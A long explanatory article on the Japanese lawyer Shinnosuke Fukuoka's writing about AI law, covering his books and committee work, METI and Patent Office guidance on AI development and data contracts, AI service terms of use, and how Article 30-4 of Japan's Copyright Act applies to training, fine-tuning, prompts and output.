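# Shinnosuke Fukuoka on Japanese AI law, contracts and governance

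## Who Shinnosuke Fukuoka is and what Fukuoka has written

Shinnosuke Fukuoka (福岡真之介) is a Japanese lawyer and a partner in the Tokyo office of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi. He sits on several committees that advise the Japanese government on AI, and he writes practical books on AI and data law, mostly for companies and their lawyers. The books explain how a company that buys, builds or uses AI should write the contract, whether it may use other people's copyrighted works, who pays when something goes wrong, and which rules it should follow.

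For most of the time Fukuoka has been writing about AI law, Japan had no comprehensive AI statute. Companies relied on general laws, such as the Civil Code and the Copyright Act, and on government guidance. The best-known guidance is the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business, which the government first issued in April 2024 for companies that develop, provide or use AI. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The Act sets policy and imposes duties to cooperate, but it contains no penalties.

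### Career

Fukuoka earned a law degree from the University of Tokyo in 1996 and a master's in law from Duke University in 2006, and is an attorney in both Japan and New York. These details come from the speaker's biography in Fukuoka's *利用規約を確認する観点と運用上の留意点*, slides from late 2025 on how schools should read the terms of use of AI services. Fukuoka's earlier employers included Nakajima Transactional Law Office, Schulte Roth & Zabel in New York and Blake Dawson Waldron in Sydney.

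AI is the newer part of Fukuoka's practice. Nishimura & Asahi's profile *Shinnosuke Fukuoka* lists restructuring, insolvency, mergers and disputes first. Fukuoka acted for the debtors Japan Airlines and Daiichi Chuo Kisen Kaisha, a shipping line, and for creditors of the memory-chip maker Elpida, the consumer lender Takefuji and the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. The profile also lists a visiting professorship at Osaka University's law school and posts in half a dozen insolvency bodies. The biography accompanying *AIのガバナンス* ("The Governance of AI"), Fukuoka's 2024 talk at the University of Tokyo, includes only the Mt. Gox case. It lists the case under 2018, when the exchange entered civil rehabilitation, a Japanese form of court-supervised restructuring.

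### The books

The first book, *IoT・AIの法律と戦略* ("Law and Strategy of the Internet of Things and AI"), was published in April 2017 and has 299 pages. Fukuoka was the editor, and Hiroshi Kuwata and Emi Ryoya, two lawyers at the same firm, were co-authors. The internet of things, or IoT, connects machines, people and information over the internet so that they exchange data and control one another. The catalogue of Japan's National Diet Library describes the book as explaining the legal problems a company must solve when it introduces IoT, AI or big data.

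A 324-page second edition, Fukuoka, Kuwata and Ryoya's *IoT・AIの法律と戦略 第2版* (2019), followed in March of that year. Part one covers how IoT and AI work and which law applies. It begins with a chapter on how IoT is changing the world, then covers IoT basics, including use cases and the elements of an IoT system. The publisher recommends the book to readers who need to know the law on building such systems and on handling personal data and big data.

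By then a separate volume on AI had already appeared, *AIの法律と論点* (2018), which the firm translates as "Artificial Intelligence: Law and Issues". Two years later a revision came out under a shorter title, Fukuoka's *AIの法律* (2020) ("The Law of AI"). It has 488 pages, and the publisher presents it as required reading for people who do legal work on AI. The firm's notice of the book, Hirao, Fukuoka and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2020), lists eleven authors, including specialists in labour law, cyber security, financial regulation, competition law, and food and farming. Fukuoka edited the volume and wrote part of it, so a given passage may not be his.

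Beside these surveys stand narrower books for people who draft agreements:

- Nishimura & Asahi's *Data Transaction Contracts and Practice* (2019), from October of that year.
- Fukuoka's *AI開発のための法律知識と契約書作成のポイント* (2020) ("Legal Knowledge for AI Development and Key Points in Drafting Contracts"), from February 2020, with 288 pages and no co-author.
- Nishimura & Asahi's *Data Contract Law (Second Edition)* (2021), from December 2021, which Fukuoka wrote with Hidetoshi Matsumura.

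Fukuoka also wrote *AI・データ倫理の教科書* (2022) ("A Textbook of AI and Data Ethics") alone. According to the publisher, it analyses how to make AI that society will accept. The first chapter discusses what ethics is and sets out a framework for ethical judgement. The second compares the AI principles of different countries and identifies what they have in common. The next chapter presents cases, and the one after it covers what companies have done, with sections on Sony, Microsoft, the marketplace operator Mercari and Fujitsu.

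The cases are Japanese scandals over data about people. Rikunabi, a job site for students, sold employers predictions of which applicants would turn down an offer. Yahoo! Score rated users of Yahoo Japan on their trustworthiness. The "bankrupts map" was a website that mapped the names and addresses of bankrupt people listed in the official gazette. The map needed no machine learning, which may be why the title has "data" in it as well as "AI". It also falls within Fukuoka's other field, insolvency law, which requires the gazette notices. The publisher's description also mentions chatbots and face recognition.

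The co-authored *Legal Issues in AI Profiling*, on personal information and privacy, came out in 2023, as did the first edition of *生成AIの法的リスクと対策*, on the legal risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. A 2024 book on decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that run on blockchain software, is not part of the AI series. In December 2024 Fukuoka and two colleagues contributed to a collection on intellectual property practice, *Understanding Intellectual Property Law*.

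Fukuoka and Sasaki published a specialised volume, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), in August 2025. It includes an interview with Makiko Takabe, a former judge who presided over intellectual property cases for more than twenty years. Fukuoka and Matsushita published the revised edition of the general guide, *生成AIの法的リスクと対策 増補改訂版* (2025), that December. Gai Matsushita had helped to draft the government's 2018 contract guidelines on AI and data.

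The revised guide has 335 pages and five chapters. After an overview, two "basic" chapters separate the risks of developing and training a model from the risks of generating and using its output. Two "applied" chapters cover building generative AI systems and the position of companies that provide AI to others. A company that only uses a chatbot could presumably stop after the third chapter. In its description of the guide, the publisher also warns about automation by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The guide costs 2,700 yen, compared with 4,400 yen for the 2020 survey, and comes from a business publisher, so it is probably meant for managers as much as for lawyers.

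### What exists in English

Nearly all of this writing is in Japanese only, but readers may not realize this from the firm's website, which translates the titles and announces the books in English. For example, *Legal Risks and Countermeasures for Generative AI* is the translated title of Fukuoka and Matsushita's Japanese guide of December 2025.

The main text for foreign readers is Fukuoka, Murata and Mizuguchi's *Legal Issues in Generative AI under Japanese Law*, a newsletter of 11 July 2023. It covers mostly the same topics as a Japanese newsletter that Fukuoka signed in April, *生成 AI における法律問題* (2023), and explains basic terms such as "training data" and "prompts" in footnotes. The Japanese version lists the risks as copyright infringement, reliance on false information, leaks of secrets, improper use of personal data, and misuse such as fake news or viruses. It then discusses only copyright,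 dividing the use of generative AI into four stages: building a large language model, fine-tuning it (further training on data from a particular field or company), entering a prompt, and producing the output. The English version also uses four stages. On the web page introducing the English version, Fukuoka (2023) described plans for a series that would cover one area of Japanese law at a time, beginning with copyright.

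Later newsletters offer English readers less. Fukuoka's *Read AI new law* (2025) is a short summary of the bill that became the AI Promotion Act. It gives the dates in the bill's history and says that the bill has four chapters and 28 articles. The commentary is only in the Japanese text of 2 April 2025, *AI新法を読み解く*, which Fukuoka signed alone. There he reports that the government gave two reasons for legislating. Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and the public was growing more anxious about it. Both versions predate the vote in parliament, so neither covers how the Act has worked in practice.

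In an English summary from that December, Fukuoka (2025) describes two risks that AI imitations of faces and voices pose for companies. Outsiders may misuse a company's characters or its employees' likenesses, and the company's own AI-made advertising may infringe someone else's rights.

No English country report or talk under Fukuoka's name is easy to find. Someone who reads only English can therefore learn how Fukuoka sets out the copyright problem and when the AI bill advanced, but can't read the contract books, the ethics textbook or the detailed analysis of the bill.

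### Committee posts

Fukuoka also has influence through government committees. The years below come from Fukuoka's 2025 slides, except for the last appointment, which appears in Nishimura & Asahi's *Shinnosuke Fukuoka appointed as member of the Cabinet Office's Expert Panel* (October 2025). METI is the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

| Year | Body | Committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | METI | Review committee for the AI and data contract guidelines |
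| 2018 | Cabinet Office | Council on human-centred AI social principles |
| 2020 | METI | Study group on sharing company data to train AI specialists |
| 2021 | METI | Study group on putting AI principles into practice |
| 2022 | Digital Agency | Task force on shared IT services for government |
| 2023 | Digital Transaction Environment Improvement Project | Expert committee on AI governance rules |
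| 2024 | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, METI | Review committee for the AI Guidelines for Business |
| 2024 | Cabinet Office | AI Institutional Study Group, whose interim report preceded the AI bill |
| 2025 | Cabinet Office | Expert Panel on AI Strategy |

The firm's profile also lists several undated posts. The most important is a seat on the study group on civil liability in the use of AI. METI published a guide to interpreting existing law on that subject, *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, in 2026. The other posts include Cabinet Office working groups on guidelines and on human resources, and secretariat work on the Patent Office's model contract guidance. Fukuoka also advised the telecommunications group NTT on its AI charter in 2020.

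### Soft law, hard law and who holds a view

Much of what these committees produce is soft law, meaning guidelines and official interpretations that influence conduct but are not legally binding. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that courts or agencies can enforce. Departing from a guideline is not itself illegal, but a company that does so may have to explain why to customers or a judge. Japan has continued to add to its soft law since the 2025 Act. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) records a non-binding code on generative AI, intellectual property and transparency from August 2026.

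In the University of Tokyo talk, Fukuoka used the government's draft paper on AI and copyright to show the limits of soft law. The subcommittee behind the draft wrote that interpreting the Copyright Act is properly a matter for the courts, case by case, but it thought a provisional view would be useful because there were hardly any cases yet. Without taking a side in the slides, Fukuoka also presented an objection from a group of copyright scholars. They feared that people would take the draft for the only officially approved reading and stretch it further as the technology changed, and they wanted it to state prominently that it was not binding.

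In the same talk, Fukuoka explains that the two kinds of law often work together. One example is Article 35 of Japan's Patent Act, which bars employers from paying unreasonable rewards for employees' inventions. Whether a reward is reasonable depends partly on how the employer consulted its staff, and the minister must issue guidelines on what to consider. Fukuoka's other example is co-regulation, in which the law sets duties such as reporting, companies design their own measures, and the government reviews them. Under Japan's statute on large digital platforms, operators disclose their terms, set up their own procedures and file reports. The government publishes its review and can ask the competition authority to step in.

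For companies, Fukuoka added internal rules and contracts to the list of tools. He closed by suggesting, in the form of a question, that no single tool, such as copyright law, can settle everything and that the tools need to fit together. It is fair to attribute this view to him because he presented it under his own name.

Committee documents are much weaker evidence of one member's opinion than signed texts are. The AI Institutional Study Group also included Keiji Tonomura, a partner at a rival firm (Chambers, *About Keiji Tonomura*), and Susumu Hirano, a professor at Chuo University who had sat on the human-centred principles council as well. A report from such a group contains what its members and the ministry's officials could accept, and any one member may have argued against a given passage. Hirano's signed talk on the bill and the study group, *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (2025), concentrates on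 the points about risk that he had raised himself.

Fukuoka's own views are found in the texts he signed, since a committee report shows only what he helped to discuss. Even signed texts need some care, because a sentence in a jointly written book can rarely be attributed to one author, and slides can include other people's words. For example, the definition of AI governance near the start of the Tokyo talk (keeping risks at a level stakeholders can accept while getting the most value from AI) is quoted from a book by Hiroki Habuka.

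## Contracts for AI development, data sharing and AI services

A company that wants AI can pay a developer to build a system or subscribe to an existing service. Either way, it usually hands over data. The advice for the two differs a lot because the company has plenty of room to negotiate when it commissions a system but very little when it subscribes.

### Commissioning an AI system

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so the customer and the developer can agree on a specification first and check the product against it later. In machine learning, a program extracts the rules from examples, and the quality of the resulting trained model depends heavily on those examples. METI therefore concludes in its contract guidelines on AI and data, *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン* (2018), that when the parties sign a contract, neither knows whether the customer's data will yield a model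 that works. Fukuoka was a member of the review committee for the guidelines.

A model can fail when the inputs it receives in use differ statistically from its training data. Its predictions may be useless for rare events that the training data hardly contain, and some error always remains. When a model performs poorly, the developer often can't tell whether the cause is the data, a setting or a bug, so the usual software remedy of finding and fixing the fault may not work.

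It is difficult for a developer to guarantee how a model will perform on unknown inputs, but the parties can still agree on a score that it must reach on a chosen set of test data. METI thinks the customer should normally prepare this test set at its own expense, because only the customer knows which mistakes would hurt its business. METI also holds that the nature of AI doesn't determine who bears the risk. The parties can adjust the price, tie part of it to a performance target, or drop the project.

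Japanese law offers two main forms for an AI development agreement. Under a contract for work (請負), the developer must deliver a finished product and is liable for its defects. Under a quasi-mandate (準委任), the developer must exercise professional care but need not deliver a finished product, although the parties may make payment depend on a deliverable. METI considers the quasi-mandate the better fit at every stage of an AI project.

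METI recommends a separate contract for each of these four stages. During the assessment, the developer signs a confidentiality agreement, looks at a small amount of data and reports whether a model seems possible. The customer has to work out what business problem it wants to solve and how it would measure success, though many customers apparently arrive with little more than a wish to introduce AI. This can take months, and the developer may charge for it. In the proof of concept, which comes next, the developer usually trains a trial model on a larger sample, sometimes over several rounds. The development stage produces the model that the customer will use. Further training on new data comes last, perhaps under a maintenance contract and perhaps with a different developer.

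If the trial model fails, the customer loses the price of the trial, not of the whole system. Working in stages also makes the two sides keep comparing their expectations, which may be just as valuable. The Japan Patent Office illustrates this with an imaginary negotiation in *技術検証（PoC）契約書（AI）*, its model contract for a proof of concept. A start-up's software estimates people's posture from video, and a free assessment shows that it can tell whether care-home residents are lying, standing or walking. When the customer, a maker of rehabilitation equipment, asks whether handing over its large stock of footage will now produce a highly accurate model, the start-up replies that they have only cleared the first step.

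Much of the bargaining is over who owns the model and who may use it. The customer paid for it and supplied the data, so it wants to own everything and keep the model away from competitors. The developer wants to reuse the work for its next client. METI considers fights over ownership often wasteful, and copyright may cover less of the model than either side thinks. It can protect the program that runs the model, but probably not the trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because nobody expressed anything creative by arranging them. Unless a contract forbids it, whoever has access to the parameters, normally the developer, may use them.

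METI's solution is to write down what each party may do, for what purpose and for how long, whether it may alter the model or supply it to others, and who shares the profits. One party can then hold the rights while the other gets the uses it needs. In the sequel to the care-home story, the Patent Office's *利用契約書（AI）*, the equipment maker gets the copyright in the software that links the model to its own system, and the start-up keeps the other copyrights. This split doesn't settle who may use the model, and the equipment maker still asks for exclusive use, arguing that its data and know-how made the model possible.

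A clause that only forbids a developer from "using" a trained model doesn't clearly stop it from making a new model from the original. The developer can train the original further on new data, or distil it by training a second model on its inputs and outputs. Both methods produce a model with new parameters, so METI advises the parties to cover both expressly. Even a well-drafted ban is hard to enforce because an outsider can't see what runs on the developer's computers. It may work better to restrict something visible, such as business with named competitors for a fixed period. Under Japan's competition law, however, it can be an abuse of a superior bargaining position for a powerful customer to take a developer's rights or block reuse without fair payment.

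The positions above on warranties, rights and reuse are METI's. Fukuoka, who wrote the 2020 book on AI development contracts, may not share all of them.

### Sharing data

Japanese law doesn't let anyone own data as such, because the Civil Code reserves ownership for physical things. In *日本におけるデータ法の体系* (2019), a newsletter on the structure of Japanese data law, Fukuoka starts from the consequence that anyone who can access data may use it freely unless a specific rule prevents it. A company that gives a partner its temperature readings without a contract has probably lost control of them.

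Fukuoka describes the exceptions as a patchwork. Contract is the most flexible, because the parties can agree on almost anything, but it generally binds only them. Trade secret law also applies to people outside the contract. It allows a company to seek damages and an injunction against someone who wrongfully obtains, uses or discloses information, if the information is useful, not publicly known and kept under secrecy controls. But a dataset becomes harder to call secret as more partners receive it. Parliament therefore created a category of "limited provision data", in force since 1 July 2019, for large collections that a company supplies to a restricted group. METI revised the data half of its guidelines to cover this category in *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン 1.1版* (2019).

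Copyright protects a database only if someone was creative in selecting or arranging the information, however much labour went into collecting it. Whether tort law protects data is uncertain. Fukuoka cites a case in which a court awarded damages for the wholesale copying of a database, but also one in which the Supreme Court suggested that tort law does not normally protect data outside copyright. A plaintiff who won in tort would probably receive damages but no injunction.

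So the parties have to settle most questions in the contract, beginning with how the data may be used. METI gives the example of a manufacturer that shares sales data with a developer, who trains a model of the buying behaviour of the manufacturer's customers. The developer then wants to add data from two of the manufacturer's competitors to build a better model, which the usual confidentiality agreement forbids. METI suggests that all three manufacturers let the developer use their data to improve only this kind of model, and that in return the developer keeps supplying them with the updated version.

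Developers clean and label raw data before training, and on some projects this takes most of the working hours. METI would decide who controls the resulting dataset by weighing what each side spent, what know-how each contributed, how secret the raw data is, and whether someone could reconstruct it from the processed version. The contract should define both "raw data" and "training dataset", because no natural line separates them.

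The farm ministry's *農業分野におけるＡＩ・データに関する契約ガイドライン*, corrected in March 2024, allows a data supplier to decline to guarantee its data, but the disclaimer fails in certain cases where relying on it would be unfair. The ministry borrows this exception from Article 572 of the Civil Code, which prevents sellers from relying on a disclaimer for problems they knew about and did not disclose. The parties may also cap the supplier's liability at the price it received.

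Fukuoka wrote *データの法律と契約* with Hidetoshi Matsumura. The first edition came out in January 2019 with 440 pages, and the firm calls the second edition *Data Contract Law*. According to Fukuoka, the book covers the laws above, strategies for data businesses and points to watch in contracts, and includes model contracts and terms. Matsumura was also the co-author of *Data Transaction Contracts and Practice*.

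Personal data needs separate treatment because two companies can't waive the rights of the people it describes. A company must use the data only for permitted purposes and may need people's consent before passing it on. According to METI's newer contract checklist, *AIの利用・開発に関する契約チェックリスト* (2025), whether sending data to an AI service counts as passing it on depends on what the provider does with it. If the provider only processes the data on the company's behalf, the company can usually treat this as entrustment (委託) and doesn't need to ask for consent. If the provider may also use the data for its own purposes or match it with other data, the law may treat this as provision to a third party, which can require consent. Transfers abroad bring extra duties, and the company may have to report a leak at the provider. The checklist describes the law as of February 2025, so a company signing now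 should check for later amendments.

Fukuoka co-wrote a 2023 book on profiling, which means using data to infer things about a person. The inference may be something the person never disclosed, so a contract that covers only the data a company collected could easily leave out the predictions the company makes from that data.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, but its setting, finding scratches in product images, comes from one of METI's examples. A manufacturer of metal casings shares inspection images with an AI developer, which is to build the detection system. Every contract is a quasi-mandate, and the developer's liability is capped at the fees it has received.

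| Stage and fee | Dispute | Clause that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment, ¥500,000 | The developer shows the 2,000 sample images to another client. | The confidentiality agreement permits use for the assessment only. The manufacturer wins. |
| Proof of concept, ¥4 million | The trial model finds 96% of scratches in studio photographs but 81% on the factory floor. The manufacturer wants a refund. | The fee pays for testing and not for a result. The developer keeps it, and the manufacturer may stop here. |
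| Development, ¥15 million, of which ¥3 million is due only if the model finds 95% of scratches in 1,000 agreed factory images | The model passes, then misses scratches on a new coating. | The performance promise covers the agreed images only. The developer keeps the ¥3 million. |
| Further training, ¥300,000 a month | The developer distils the model and sells the result to a competitor. | The contract forbids distillation by name and bars sales to three listed competitors for two years. The manufacturer wins. |

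The manufacturer will probably resent the dispute about the coating most. It could have put coated casings into the test set, had it known that they were coming. (It should also have set a limit on false alarms, since a model that flags every casing finds all the scratches.)

If the missed scratches lead to a recall that costs ¥80 million, the manufacturer must first show that the developer failed to take professional care, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the model missed them. Even if it succeeds, the cap limits its damages to ¥19.5 million plus the monthly fees it has paid.

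### Accepting a provider's terms

Most organisations that use AI never negotiate anything like this. They accept standard terms, and even finding all of those takes some effort. In the slides Fukuoka prepared for schools in late 2025, he lists six documents for ChatGPT alone, including a privacy policy, usage policies and separate terms for business customers. He recommends checking nine things:

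- what the terms prohibit
- who owns the output, and on what conditions the user may use it
- whether the provider trains its AI on what users enter
- whether the provider owes a duty of confidentiality
- how the provider handles personal information
- age limits, if pupils will use the service
- whether users must label AI output as such
- disclaimers of liability
- which court and which country's law apply

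Fukuoka listed ten items in the University of Tokyo talk of February 2024. The list did not include age limits, but it had separate entries for commercial use and for indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses, for instance when a third party sues. A company that publishes AI output should probably put indemnities back on the list.

The same talk used OpenAI's terms at the time as an example. Users guaranteed that they held all the rights needed to submit their input. OpenAI transferred to users its rights, "if any", in the output. That qualification is useful because there may be no copyright in the output to transfer. OpenAI could also use the input and output to develop and improve its services.

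Fukuoka's slides include a prompt that asks an AI system to summarise the six documents for anyone who doesn't want to read them. For each item, the AI should give the relevant clause in Japanese translation, then a summary, then advice for the user. It should use the latest published terms, link to its sources and write for schools. Where the terms are vague or don't cover an item, it should say so and assess the risk. Fukuoka demonstrates the prompt by using ChatGPT with GPT-5 on the terms of Google's Gemini.

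He warns that users should adapt the prompt and shouldn't trust the result completely, because the AI may invent answers. Asking for clauses and links is a sensible precaution, because the reader can check each answer against the original. The prompt covers only eight of the nine items. It omits age limits, which a school needs to check.

METI published its checklist on 18 February 2025, according to Baker McKenzie, and it covers both custom development and ready-made services. It deals with the information a user puts into a service and with what comes out. For the input, a user should check how the contract defines it, what the provider may do with it, how securely and how long the provider keeps it, and who else may receive it. The definition matters because the provider may be free to use anything that falls outside it. Fukuoka's nine points include neither definitions nor deletion. METI's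 list leaves out indemnities, liability caps, termination and governing law, which it tells readers to examine separately, so a company would benefit from using both lists.

### Where contracts stop working

Checking terms is of limited use if the provider won't change them. An unnamed member of the group behind the checklist made this point at its first meeting, according to METI's *AI利活用に伴う契約時の留意事項の検討 第1回検討会 議事要旨* (2024). The secretariat replied in its slides for the second meeting that cloud service providers might revise their terms if users made reasonable requests. According to the finished checklist, unless a term is unlawful or intolerable, it may be sensible for the user of a ready-made service to accept the terms and change its own practice, above all by not entering unnecessary information. That is realistic, but the company may have to give up part of what it wanted the service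 for. Fukuoka notes that the Civil Code makes some unfair clauses in standard terms void. A user would probably have to go to court to benefit from this.

Many services also run on another company's model. For example, a firm hired to set up a customer chatbot may use a model run by an outside supplier. The firm is bound by the supplier's terms, so it can't safely promise its client to delete data that the supplier keeps. METI's *AI利活用に伴う契約時の留意事項の検討 第3回検討会 議事要旨* (2024) records a suggestion that the checklist should tell users to look into the firm's contract with its supplier, and a reply that demanding the contract's details from providers would go too far. METI decided to advise users to review the supplier's terms as far as they can.

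Outsiders are harder to deal with because they never agreed to the contract. Suppose a former employee of the developer in the invented example sells the inspection images to a data broker. The manufacturer can claim against the developer, up to the cap, but it has no contract with the broker. Against the broker, it would have to rely on trade secret law and show that it had restricted access to the images and kept them out of public view. Website terms that forbid AI training have the same weakness when the person collecting the data never accepted them. The developer also faces claims from outsiders, since a cap agreed with the manufacturer doesn't limit what an injured customer can claim.

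## Using copyrighted works to build and use generative AI

Copyright owners can sue a company they have never dealt with. Anyone who copies other people's novels or photographs to train a model therefore needs permission or an exception in the Copyright Act. Anyone who publishes the model's output may also need one or the other.

In the newsletter of 28 April 2023, Fukuoka warns that people get confused when they treat the four stages, from building a large model to producing output, as one. Most companies need to consider only the last three, because building a large model takes advanced skills and a lot of money. The law is the same for text and images.

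*AIと著作権に関する考え方について* ("On the Approach to AI and Copyright") is a good check on these views. A subcommittee of Japan's Council for Cultural Affairs published it on 15 March 2024. The council advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is in charge of copyright policy. The document is the non-binding final version of the draft that Fukuoka discussed in the University of Tokyo talk. He was not one of the subcommittee's thirteen members.

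### What Article 30-4 allows

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has been in force in its present form since 1 January 2019. It allows anyone to use a work without permission, by any method, on three conditions:

- The purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work, or to let someone else enjoy them.
- The use goes no further than necessary.
- The use does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner, given the type and purpose of the work and the way it is used.

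The first condition rests on an economic argument. People pay for a novel or a film because they want to read or watch it. Someone who copies a painting only to test a new printer isn't trying to enjoy it, so the painter normally loses no sale.

The statute gives three examples of uses without an enjoyment purpose: testing technology for recording or otherwise using works, "information analysis", and computer processing in which no person perceives the work's expression. Information analysis means extracting information about language, sounds, images or other elements from many works or other large amounts of data, and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing it. Fukuoka concludes that AI training normally fits this definition.

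A use loses the exception if any of its purposes is enjoyment of the copied work. According to the subcommittee, a developer who trains a model on photographs can still rely on Article 30-4 even if they look forward to enjoying the new pictures it makes. Copying a huge number of works does not by itself go beyond what is necessary, since machine learning needs a lot of data.

Unreasonable harm is the vaguest condition. The Agency for Cultural Affairs asks whether the use competes with the owner's existing market or blocks a potential future one. In the standard example, a company sells a database organised for analysis, and a developer copies it for training without paying. Fukuoka also uses this example, but in 2023 he thought it was unclear what else would count as unreasonable harm.

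### Building a large model

Fukuoka therefore holds that a developer usually needs no permission for training. The subcommittee agrees but extends the database example. A news site might publish articles for people to read and also sell access to an API that lets programs fetch the same articles in a form suited to analysis. Article 30-4 may not cover a developer who copies the public pages in bulk to avoid paying, if the copied material includes enough of the database's creative selection or arrangement.

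The exception may also not apply even if the database is not yet on sale. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to collect theirs. If a site blocks AI crawlers in this way and its past business suggests that it will sell a database for analysis, a developer who gets around the block may be harming the future market for that database. Some members disagreed, and one objection was that the harm would be to the database, not to each article in it.

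An owner's announcement that nobody may train on a work doesn't have the same effect. The subcommittee reasons that exceptions exist to allow uses without the owner's consent, so an objection alone can't cancel them.

Terms of use are harder because a user may have agreed to them. For example, Fukuoka mentions a website whose terms forbid commercial use or AI training, and data that a company received under a contract for another purpose. In Japan, the question of whether such terms can take away a freedom granted by the Copyright Act is known as the problem of "copyright override". Fukuoka calls the debate complicated and doesn't take a side. The subcommittee's point about objections doesn't resolve it, since a developer could presumably break a contract without infringing copyright. A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of training data is probably better off blocking crawlers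 and selling a dataset than relying on its terms alone.

The subcommittee accepts that developers often can't tell whether a page is pirated, but it wants them to strictly avoid sites they know carry pirated works. Collecting from such a site doesn't automatically make the training unlawful, but it makes a court more likely to hold the developer responsible if the model later produces infringing output.

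Besides objecting to piracy, creators told the subcommittee they feared that AI companies would use their works without asking, then flood the market with imitations and take their jobs. The subcommittee mainly answered that copyright doesn't protect a style, so works that share only a style with the originals don't cause the kind of harm that Article 30-4 excludes. But some members thought it might count as unreasonable harm if AI output replaced the demand for a particular creator. This seems to me the most serious challenge to the permissive view of training, because that view assumes that analysis doesn't harm the owner.

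Masahiro Kurita, a law professor at Nagoya University, explains in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* that requiring permission could make training too expensive to attempt, because a developer collecting web pages would have to decide which of them contain copyrighted works, find every owner and ask. Letting owners remove their material could also make models less accurate. But Kurita also considers the right to refuse and to negotiate a price an important way for creators to earn an independent living. Satoshi Narihara of Kyushu University, in *生成AIとメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題*, treats how news organisations should share in the gains as unresolved. The subcommittee thought it would be hard to justify a compensation scheme within copyright law, but it was open to encouraging payment through the market.

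### Fine-tuning

Fukuoka compares fine-tuning to ordering a semi-tailored suit, and he applies the same rule to it as to building a large model. This part of the newsletter probably needs updating most, because fine-tuning often uses a small set of works that the developer chose for their particular character.

According to the subcommittee, a developer has an enjoyment purpose if they do the extra training to make the model reproduce creative expression from the training works. One example is deliberate overfitting, or training a model so closely on its examples that it repeats them. Training on a few works by one illustrator is less clear. The illustrator's style is only an idea, but the works may also share specific expression, such as the design of a recurring character. A developer who wants that design to appear in the output needs permission.

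Courts would have to infer the developer's purpose from the circumstances. A few close copies in the output normally prove little, but very frequent copies suggest that the developer wanted them, unless users were asking for them.

If the training infringed copyright, the owner can ask a court to order the developer to remove the work from a dataset it is likely to use again. The subcommittee doesn't think courts would usually order a developer to destroy the model, since most models can produce plenty of output that doesn't resemble any training work. A court might if the model were very likely to produce close copies.

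### Entering a prompt

Fukuoka is more cautious about prompts. A user who pastes in one article or uploads one picture isn't processing a large amount of data, so this usually isn't information analysis. The user then has to consider whether anyone is meant to enjoy the work. Someone who enters a picture of a favourite character to get more pictures of it may well have an enjoyment purpose. Fukuoka adds that someone else's prompt may itself be a copyrighted work.

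The Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body, is more permissive in its model guidelines for companies, which Fukuoka quoted in the University of Tokyo talk. It holds that merely entering someone else's work into a generative AI tool does not in principle infringe copyright, and neither does using such works for fine-tuning or improving prompts. It makes an exception for users who enter a work to generate something identical or similar.

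The subcommittee took a similar view to the association. It regards the processing of a prompt as information analysis, so Article 30-4 can apply even to a single work, but not if the user wants output that resembles it. In practice, this approach and Fukuoka's often lead to the same result. Under both, a user who asks for a list of the companies named in an article is probably safe, while one who wants a lookalike of a cartoon character is at risk. But on Fukuoka's reading, the user can't rely on the statutory example and has to show in some other way that there was no enjoyment purpose. He quoted the association's text in his slides without saying whether he agreed with it.

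Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question, doesn't clearly fit any of Fukuoka's four stages. The operator usually copies the documents into a searchable database first. In the subcommittee's view, Article 30-4 allows this copying if the operator doesn't intend the answers to repeat creative expression from the documents. If the operator does intend that, a separate exception, Article 47-5, may apply, but only to minor excerpts that accompany the search or analysis. Longer passages normally need permission.

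In August 2025 the publishers of the Japanese newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, in the Tokyo District Court over the use of their articles. The Nikkei and the Asahi also accused it of ignoring their robots.txt files. Under the subcommittee's approach, the outcome would depend a lot on how much of each article Perplexity's answers repeated and whether the newspapers were selling their articles as data.

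### Producing output

Output infringes copyright if it is similar to an existing work and was created in reliance on that work. Japanese courts find similarity if a person can directly perceive the essential expressive features of the earlier work in the new one. Sharing only an idea or a commonplace phrase does not make two works similar.

Reliance is easier to judge when a human is the author. Courts infer it from signs such as the author's chance to see the earlier work or a very close resemblance between the two works. But a person using AI may never have seen a work that was in the training data. Yasuyuki Echi (愛知靖之), in *AIによるコンテンツ生成と依拠性*, attributes the difficulty to the model's internal processing, which is hard to inspect. Scholars disagree about whether the test for reliance should differ between humans and AI.

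Fukuoka describes two theories about whether AI output relies on a work in the training data. According to one, it doesn't, because training breaks the work into fragments that are no more than ideas. According to the other, it does, simply because the AI was trained on the work. Fukuoka doesn't choose between them in the newsletter.

The subcommittee is closer to the theory based on training data. If the work was in the data and the output is similar, the subcommittee would normally presume reliance, even if the user had never heard of the work. The user could rebut this by showing that a filter or some other feature of the system prevents the model from reproducing what it learned. Some members thought a filter wouldn't remove reliance and would only show that the user wasn't negligent. If the user didn't know the work and it wasn't in the training data, the resemblance is a coincidence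 and the output doesn't infringe.

Fukuoka expects a user who infringes unknowingly to face an injunction but probably not damages. A court can order someone to stop infringing without finding fault, but damages require intent or negligence, and users normally can't find out what a model was trained on. The subcommittee agrees that a user without fault owes no damages, but adds that the copyright owner may be able to recover a reasonable licence fee as unjust enrichment. An injunction can also be expensive, because a company that has printed an infringing picture on its packaging might have to destroy the packaging.

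A user who names an artist or a character in a prompt will find it harder to claim they didn't know the work. Fukuoka gives the examples of asking for a text in the style of the novelist Haruki Murakami and asking for a Pokémon-like character. Neither request contains Murakami's writing or a Pokémon picture, but the name may lead the model to draw on works it learned from, and Fukuoka thinks a court would then find reliance more readily. He considers reliance obvious when a user uploads the picture itself. The copyright owner must still prove similarity. A new story that merely sounds like Murakami shouldn't infringe, but a character that looks very much like Pikachu could.

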